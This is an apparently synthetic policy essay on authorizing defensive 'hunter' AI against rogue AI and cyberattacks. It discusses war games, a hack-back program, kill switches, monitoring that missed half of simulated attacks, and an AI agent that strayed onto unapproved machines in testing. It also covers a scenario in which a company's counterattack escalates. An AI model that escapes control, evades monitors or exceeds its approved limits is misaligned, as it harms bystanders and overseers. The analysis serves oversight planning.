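An exercise like this is good at exposing missing plans. If experienced officials don't know which systems they could switch off, or whom to call in Beijing, a real government would probably have the same trouble. Several of these gaps came up in all four runs, so they were not just one group's oversight. But the exercise gives no evidence about how likely a rogue AI is, because RAND wrote one into the scenario. RAND also scripted the week it took to identify the attacker, and nobody tested a shutdown or a counterattack on working systems.

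Findings from war games can also depend on a single event. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper about how to judge such games, describes an exercise based on the Hugging Face incident that led to four published findings, each from one event in the game. A different ruling on one of those events might have removed a finding.

### An unsanctioned launch during the crisis

No company in the scenario released its own hunter. If one had done so in the first half, it would probably have made the attacker harder to identify. Investigators would have found two kinds of software spreading without permission, and the hunter might have deleted copies of the rogue AI that they needed to study. The FBI took more care with the Exchange servers, copying each web shell before deleting it.

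A hunter AI would also cross borders. If China was behind the attack, it might mistake an American company's software on Chinese machines for official retaliation before the president had decided whether to retaliate. If a rogue AI was behind it, the same intrusion could ruin the cooperation with China that the United States needed. Either way, the company would have narrowed the president's choices while officials were still working out who or what was behind the attack.

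The Hugging Face incident is a small example of how long the facts can take to come out. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* dates Hugging Face's disclosure to July 16 and OpenAI's to July 21. An outsider who struck back between those dates, thinking the attack came from criminals or a hostile state, could have hit an American AI company's test.

Still, a company with a working hunter would have what the participants lacked. Many participants noted that most AI talent is in the private sector. A week is also a long time to wait, since an outbreak that doubled every day would become 128 times as large. If the hunter were as good as the company believed, holding it back could be a worse mistake than deploying it.

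But the company could offer the hunter to the government instead of launching it. Officials who badly wanted a way to strike back would have strong reason to answer quickly, and they could compare the company's estimate with those of its competitors. The offer might fail if the rogue AI had already compromised the telephone and data networks, a problem participants raised in one run. That risk is a reason for the company and the government to make arrangements before a crisis.

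Two of the groups discussed vigilantes directly, though they meant ordinary civilians rather than companies. Some participants thought the public might need to destroy dangerous robots and other connected machines as a form of civil defense. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement.

### A company whose counterattack escalates

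*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone. One story centers on an unauthorized counterattack. By 2029, robotics companies own fleets of robots that can mine, manufacture and possibly fight. The companies ask for authority to help defend their home countries, but legislatures keep putting off a decision. Employees who trust the government resign, and those who remain become more loyal to their company than to their country.

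Foreign spy drones then approach one company's facilities. The company destroys them in self-defense but also attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. Its government sends in law enforcement. The executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, secretly launch a cyberattack on that government to distract it and make it more willing to fight the foreign country. The government traces the attack and responds with military force, which sets off fighting between other robotics companies and their governments. Eventually, a company releases a biological weapon, hoping its private vaccine will protect its staff and give it something to bargain with. The bargaining fails, and most people die.

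Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility, not a forecast. A long chain of events is unlikely even when each step is plausible. If the scenario needed five escalations, each with an even chance of following the last, all five would happen only about 3% of the time. But the first few steps would be bad enough, since a company could start a conflict between two countries even if nobody used a biological weapon.

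The company in the story acts partly out of fear and resentment, so it doesn't exactly fit the model of the curse. The resignations would also make an honest mistake more likely, because the people most likely to question a counterattack have left. Slow authorization contributes to the disaster as well. A clear decision by the legislature before the drones arrived, even a refusal, might have settled what the company was allowed to do.

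### Preparing an authorized response

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that threats of punishment would deter a rogue AI. Writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, they want the government to prepare dedicated teams and resources before an AI escapes. They also propose studying rogue AI on a computer with no outside connection. They want defensive methods kept more secret because developers now train AI on public discussions of how to catch it. They don't specify who would join the teams or what equipment the teams would need.

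The RAND participants' requests supply part of that list. They wanted communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. They also wanted agreements with manufacturers on how to shut down particular machines, and specialists who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI, perhaps from the AI companies. A company's hunter could be one of these prepared resources if independent experts had already tested it and the government had set the conditions for its use.

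Other preparations could make an escape less likely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments improve the protection of models' trained parameters, which are needed to run a copy.

Gruetzemacher's measures against a hostile AI require different levels of approval. The mildest stay within a single facility and include using another AI against the hostile one there. He places Vermeer's tool AI a level higher, alongside cutting off networks and groups of datacenters. Shutting down power grids could harm billions of people, so it would require the highest political approval. For accidents in which no AI is fighting back, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. The authorities would set the trigger in advance, so nobody would have to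 seek permission during the emergency.

AI developers are starting to build something similar for their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a fast shutdown is of little use if nobody notices the problem. In ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and consistently caught only eight.

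Officials may also hesitate because the response could kill people. Gruetzemacher argues they would be more willing to approve an emergency shutdown if the country had already protected its food, medicine and power supplies. Faster approval would give companies less reason to act alone, and the preparations would also help in large cyberattacks that don't involve a rogue AI.

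## Proposals for who should authorize defensive AI

US law leaves companies very little room to act defensively on other people's machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars anyone from entering a computer without authorization, even in response to an attack. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue. The ban applies whether a company wants to repair a stranger's server or take revenge. The act exempts lawfully authorized activity by law enforcement agencies. The FBI could therefore delete the Exchange web shells with a warrant, but a security firm that did the same on its own would have risked prosecution.

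Some politicians want to loosen the ban. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to let the president issue letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave private shipowners to attack enemy vessels. Congress had not acted on it by early March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. Security leaders told the outlet that letting many private groups pursue criminals could harm innocent people and disrupt investigations. In March 2026, a new national cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*).

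### The August 2026 program

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gives companies a legal route. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders a federal body, the National Coordination Center, to create a program in which American companies act against foreign criminal groups under government control. The companies may secretly enter systems to gather information, and they may also disrupt or destroy systems and data. An operation would go through four steps:

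1. The company passes vetting of its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, its facilities and its staff. It then signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.
2. The company collects information about threats, for example from private clients, and proposes an operation.
3. Two executive directors, one from each department, review the proposal and confer. The company needs written approval before it can act.
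4. The company carries out the operation under government supervision. If it finds that it has strayed outside the approved limits, for instance onto a computer in the United States, it must stop and notify the center.

The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. Some of the rules are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully judge how strict the program is.

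A target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests. The program excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, but officials are to assume that a group is neither unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary.

These limits leave most of the defenses in the opening example illegal. The two directors could permit a company to attack a foreign gang's servers, but before it could repair an American hospital's infected computers, the company would also need any other authorization the law requires for actions directed at Americans, such as a judge's. A rogue AI would probably not qualify as a target, since it isn't a foreign group.

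The memorandum does not make clear what happens if the two directors disagree, which could greatly affect how often harmful operations go ahead. Suppose that twenty companies can propose operations and that each director makes an independent estimate as reliable as a company's. At least one company will almost certainly propose a harmful operation with a value of −1. If one director decides alone, the operation goes ahead about 15% of the time. If both must approve, it goes ahead about 2% of the time, but the chance of approving a beneficial operation with a value of +1 falls from 84% to 71%. Directors who relied on the company's own evidence would do worse, as the No-IP case suggests.

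The memorandum never mentions AI. It tells the center to use automation to streamline the program, which seems to mean paperwork more than attacks. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* interprets this as encouraging automation in general, and warns that AI agents would soon outpace human oversight and be more likely to exceed approved limits. Approving each operation in writing works badly for an agent that chooses its targets as it goes. By the time a company discovered that its agent had moved onto American machines, as Claude did during testing, the agent might have changed thousands of them. The directors could approve limits for the agent instead of a list of targets, but they would then have to judge how reliably it keeps to those limits, which is much harder.

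The program's operating procedures were due by October 11. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that, four days after that deadline, the administration was still working to fill the leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The directors' first report is due in February 2027.

### Arguments for the program and warnings about it

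The administration bases its case on the size of the problem and the skill of American companies. Consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that some companies in effect have the intelligence capabilities of a state and could give operations against ransomware gangs and scammers the speed and scale they need.

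The $20.8 billion measures the crime, and nobody knows how much of it the program would prevent. Police seizures of attack-for-hire websites reduced attacks for six weeks at most, which is a reason not to expect too much. A better argument for the program is that a company with a legal way to propose a defense has less reason to launch one alone.

Many of the warnings concern attribution, or finding out who is behind an attack. CSIS points out that criminals and states have become harder to tell apart. Some gangs take money or orders from governments, and some Chinese government hackers commit crimes on the side. Working out who is who could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. CSIS also describes the memorandum as forbidding action against any group associated with a state, but its wording is looser, so a gang that worked for Russian intelligence half the time could still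 be a legal target. The assumption that groups are independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise will speed up approvals, but it will also lead to more attacks on groups that a government wants to protect.

Such attacks could escalate. The law firm Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that US adversaries who work with criminals might step up their own campaigns in response, and that participating companies could be among the victims. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that security experts raised similar concerns as soon as the White House published the memorandum. Companies also worry about their employees' physical safety, because the program's targets could include Mexican drug cartels. A company could also disrupt an American or allied intelligence operation against the gang it is targeting, so the memorandum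 requires the program to coordinate with other agencies.

This checking takes time, but the program mostly targets gangs that operate for years, so a delay of a few weeks usually does little harm. The same delay would be a serious flaw in an emergency system. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and giving companies a list of permitted targets along with the intelligence behind it. The slowest part of the work would then be done before anyone proposes an operation.

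Companies would still carry considerable legal risk. Cooley considers it unclear whether the law enforcement exemption covers a private company that acts for the government, so anyone harmed might be able to sue, and the company would have to argue the point in court. The memorandum also lets the departments require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. (Cooley describes the bond as mandatory, but the text makes it optional.)

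CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. This would attract more companies, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. People whose machines were damaged would also have nobody to sue. A narrower protection, covering only operations that stay within their approved limits, would keep that incentive and still protect companies that followed the government's instructions.

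### The most permissive country

Obeying national law does not fully solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Careful procedures within each country can still leave a large risk. Suppose twenty governments each decide by a majority vote of five independent experts, so that each wrongly authorizes a defense with a value of −1 only about 3% of the time. If one government's approval is enough, there is a 47% chance that at least one authorizes it.

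The August program fits this description fairly well. American officials decide whether an American company may break into a computer in Brazil or Romania. They must respect US international obligations, but the memorandum does not require them to ask the other country. Its rule about stopping an operation gives examples of exceeding the limits, and all of them are mistakes that affect Americans or computers in the United States. If China adopted the same rules, Chinese officials could decide which American servers a Chinese company might enter.

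Other countries keep some influence because most have their own laws against unauthorized access, and Cooley notes that a contract with the US government gives no immunity from those laws. But a foreign prosecutor can act only after the damage is done, and only against companies with staff or property within reach. Foreign law therefore deters an established multinational with offices in thirty countries much more than a start-up with one office in Virginia, though the multinational is not obviously more likely to make a mistake.

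Baldoni (2026) proposes in *Fighting AI with AI* that the United States and its European allies adopt compatible protocols for containing AI attacks, sharing information across borders and deploying defensive agents. That would speed up cooperation, but allies with identical protocols could still disagree about launching a particular defensive agent. The curse between countries disappears only if the country where the agent would act on machines also has to agree, and then a single unhelpful government can block a repair. One compromise would give that government a few hours to object to any action its citizens could easily undo, and require its explicit consent for anything more drastic.

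### Other designs

Governments and companies have several alternatives to approving each operation separately. The table compares them with the August program. Some entries are judgments about how a design would probably work, because nobody has tried that design in an emergency.

| Design | Who decides | Approvals needed | Speed in an emergency | Enforcement | People outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
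| August 2026 program | Two US officials | Written approval for each operation | Unknown, possibly slow | Contract, possible bond, criminal law | No vote, with special safeguards for Americans |
| Agreement among AI developers | The companies | Whatever they agree | Hours, if they prepare | Mainly reputation | No vote |
| Agreement between rival states | The states that sign | Usually all must sign, and any may leave | Fast for actions agreed beforehand | Threat of retaliation | No vote |
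| Mandate approved in advance | A government or legislature | One decision for a type of emergency | Minutes | Law and loss of the mandate | Officials can consult them beforehand |
| International body | Member states | Depends on the body, with vetoes in some | Probably days or longer | Weak against large states | Represented only by their governments |

AI developers have already begun to agree on how to control advanced models. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to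 set safety standards.

The accord would do little to prevent a deliberate launch. Companies are supposed to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, but a company that sends its AI into strangers' machines to stop a worm intends to do so. The accord also doesn't require a company to get another's approval for anything. Good controls could still make each company's judgment more reliable. If they cut a company's chance of wrongly launching a defense from 15.9% to 5%, the chance that at least one of six companies launches it would fall from 65% to 26%. Requiring a second company to agree would reduce that chance much further.

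The accord also has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei said it was only "a start". Its regular meetings may be the most useful part in an emergency, since they give the companies the contacts they would need to share estimates quickly. Nobody else can count on learning what the companies have built. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel them to share information about their latest models.

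Rival states could make agreements before either deploys a defensive AI. Hendrycks and colleagues already want states to explain in advance what would provoke sabotage. The same talks could cover which defensive actions neither state should treat as an attack, and how each would identify its own agents. In the RAND exercise, such an agreement might have kept China from mistaking an American hunter AI for retaliation. But if an agent can identify itself to China, anyone who steals the code can also identify it, and either state can leave the agreement when it is most needed.

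Mandates approved in advance are the most promising design for responding to fast attacks. Baldoni proposes that governments define thresholds and let companies take narrow, reversible steps once an attack crosses them. A cloud company could suspend an agent running on its own hardware or cut off that agent's access, and a defensive agent could block connections or redirect traffic almost instantly. Entering another country's systems would still require a government's approval. This keeps the quickest actions on systems the company controls, where a mistake does less damage to others.

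A government could extend the idea to other people's machines by naming one responder for each type of emergency. Only that responder could launch a defense, which would eliminate both the curse and the danger of seventeen companies repairing the same server at once. With the earlier assumptions and even odds that a defense is good, one responder who acts immediately does better than a five-company majority vote if waiting for the vote would destroy more than about 26% of the benefit. Letting any company launch on its own does better than the vote only if waiting would destroy more than about 53%.

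Any mandate has a weakness, because whoever writes it must judge a defense before knowing the attack. A legislature that approves "removal of self-spreading malware from hospital networks" cannot know whether removing next year's malware will disrupt the software that runs the pumps. A mandate should therefore cover specific commands that engineers have tested on specific equipment, and it should expire unless renewed. Authorities would still need an emergency vote for an unfamiliar attack.

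International bodies are better suited to setting these rules than to approving individual launches. A worm could spread across half the internet while diplomats waited for instructions, and a Security Council veto could then block a response. Governments could take two years to negotiate in advance which emergencies justify crossing a border, and this would not delay the response to any particular attack.

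### Restraint over the cryptography findings

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave an unusually clear example of companies holding back together. They announced in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also consulted officials about what to disclose and when.

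This was a unilateralist situation because either company could have released the details by posting a paper. A company might have done so with good intentions, to make banks and software makers fix their systems sooner. Instead, both backed a call by the National Security Agency (NSA) to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

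The case is weaker evidence for coordination than it looks. The companies have not published exact timelines, so each may have decided to stay quiet before it knew about the other. Two naive actors would both hold back from a harmful release about 71% of the time, so restraint in a group this small isn't surprising. Holding back was also relatively easy because the companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat. A company watching a worm shut down hospitals would be under far more pressure to act.

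OpenAI and Anthropic limited publication and access but not the research. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the companies opposed calls to restrict American research on cryptography, arguing that "American labs are not the only research labs". If other labs can find the same weaknesses, an agreement between two companies gives time to repair them but cannot keep them secret permanently.

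Secrecy also harmed people outside the group. Neither the companies nor the government identified which encryption standards were affected, so a bank could not tell whether its systems were at risk. Rumors spread, including fears that much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Some of this was avoidable, because three days before the joint statement the NSA had urged an immediate change of encryption while a separate government statement played down the danger. A group that plans to keep a dangerous secret should also agree on what it will tell everyone else.

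### Scoring an autonomous defense

Whoever decides needs a way to judge whether people can control a defensive AI. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for systems that states operate. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five questions and take a weighted average:

- Does the operator understand how the system behaves? (25%)
- Can the operator predict what it will target? (25%)
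- Can a person stop it while it is running? (30%)
- Is there time to step in before an action becomes irreversible? (10%)
- Can outsiders review its actions afterward? (10%)

The passing score is higher when a possible target is more likely to be civilian. Let π be the highest probability that any one of the possible targets is civilian. With the weights above and a requirement that military advantage be at least 15 times the harm, the passing score is 0.7π + 0.28. It is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if a target is certainly civilian.

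Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyberattacks that governments or security firms have attributed to states, including WannaCry. All of them failed, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. They then scored a hypothetical defensive AI with a public legal review, a kill switch, and action logs that legislators examine. It received 0.91, which is enough to pass unless the target is almost certainly civilian.

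As a check, Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model apply the same criteria without access to the original scores. The copies' scores were close to one another, and all eleven attacks again failed the test, but the invented system scored only 0.80 to 0.82. It would pass with those scores only if π were below about 0.75. Nayak and colleagues accept that their one example of a passing system may not hold up.

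The agreement among the three copies shouldn't count for much, because copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Their disagreement with the researchers is more informative. The people who designed the system passed it and raters with no stake in it did not, as one would expect when a company scores its own defensive AI. An authorizing body should have outsiders do the scoring, preferably people and models of several kinds. A system whose approval depends on whether it scores 0.91 or 0.81 is too close to the threshold for a single team to decide.

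The passing score does not fit the opening example well. Hospitals and home routers are civilian, so a defense would need to score 0.98, which no system in the paper reaches. But that standard comes from the laws of war, which restrict attacks on civilians, and a company repairing a hospital's server is trying to help the civilian. The five questions are still useful as a checklist. The one about stopping the system will cause the most trouble, because speed is the main advantage of defensive systems and, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, they often lack a real-time override by design.

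The paper also proposes that the legislature, not just the executive, should approve any autonomous cyber weapon that may act against civilian targets. Its suggested treaty would make a state responsible for harm its system causes, even if no person chose the target, unless the system had a passing score and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception looks like a mistake, because an AI exceeding its limits is one of the main dangers, and a state could avoid paying for the damage by scoring its own system generously.

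### Whether the people affected should vote

None of these designs gives a vote to the clinic whose server might crash. Including clinics would be fairer, and it could also make decisions more accurate, because a hospital engineer may know that an old pump controller fails when patched, while an AI company probably won't. Owners of affected systems are also less likely to make the same errors as the companies, so their opinions are more valuable than those of a few more companies using the same AI model.

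Millions of router owners cannot vote during a fast attack, however, and a company that described its defense to all of them would also reveal it to the attacker. Representatives could decide on their behalf. For example, a hospital association could appoint an on-call engineer, with security clearance if necessary, who can exempt particular equipment without blocking the whole defense. This would protect ventilators and interfere less with the defense than giving every hospital a veto.

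Owners could also authorize repairs to their own machines in advance. An internet provider might ask customers, when they sign up, whether an approved responder may repair their router in an emergency. If customers refuse, the provider could quarantine their infected devices instead. Many customers would click "agree" without reading, so the provider should tell them afterward what the responder changed.

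Foreign owners are the hardest to include because a legislature or court represents, at best, the people in its own country. This is another reason to require the consent of the country where the machines are.

### A company that will ignore the result

A company may intend to launch its tool regardless of what the others decide. Denying it a vote would not stop the launch, so it may be better to keep it in the discussion, where the others can see its evidence, learn about flaws in the tool, and prepare hospitals for what might happen.

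A financial penalty alone is unlikely to deter such a company. Cathedral raised $160 million within months of its founding, so a $1 million bond would be less than 1% of that, and the publicity from a successful rescue could be worth more than the bond. The bond would have to grow with the company's resources and the number of machines its AI could reach, and if forfeited, it should go to the people whose machines break.

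Physical control over the AI would work better. Baldoni points out that a company hosting an AI agent can often restrict or stop it. If a security firm rents its processors, the cloud company could suspend an unauthorized launch within minutes, provided that the contract allows it and somebody is watching. A host could not stop a large developer that owns its datacenters, or a small group running an open-weight model on its own machines. That leaves criminal law and the chance that an insider refuses to take part or warns the authorities in time.

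### Whether authorization protects the already powerful

Authorization gives power to whoever grants it. The August program requires companies to have a proven record in cyber operations, but breaking into other people's systems without permission is illegal, so mainly government contractors and firms that do authorized testing can qualify. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are writing safety standards that smaller rivals may later have to meet. In the cryptography case, two companies and one government knew about weaknesses that could affect people worldwide. A government in that position could use a weakness for spying before anyone fixed it.

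Governments appear to recognize part of the problem. The memorandum requires eligibility rules that let small companies take part, and CSIS sees the program as a way to open a market that has long shut out start-ups. More participants would make the program fairer to companies, but more people would also propose attacks, so the officials who approve attacks would have to be stricter.

Letting everyone act alone would not spread power more evenly, because only those with a capable AI can launch a defense. The clinic has no say under either system, but authorization at least lets it find out who approved the defense and challenge the decision. This depends on the authority publishing its decisions and the harm each defense did after the emergency, and on keeping the people who approve defenses separate from the companies that sell them. The August program requires approval from two federal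 officials, which formally meets the second condition. Its first report goes to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it.
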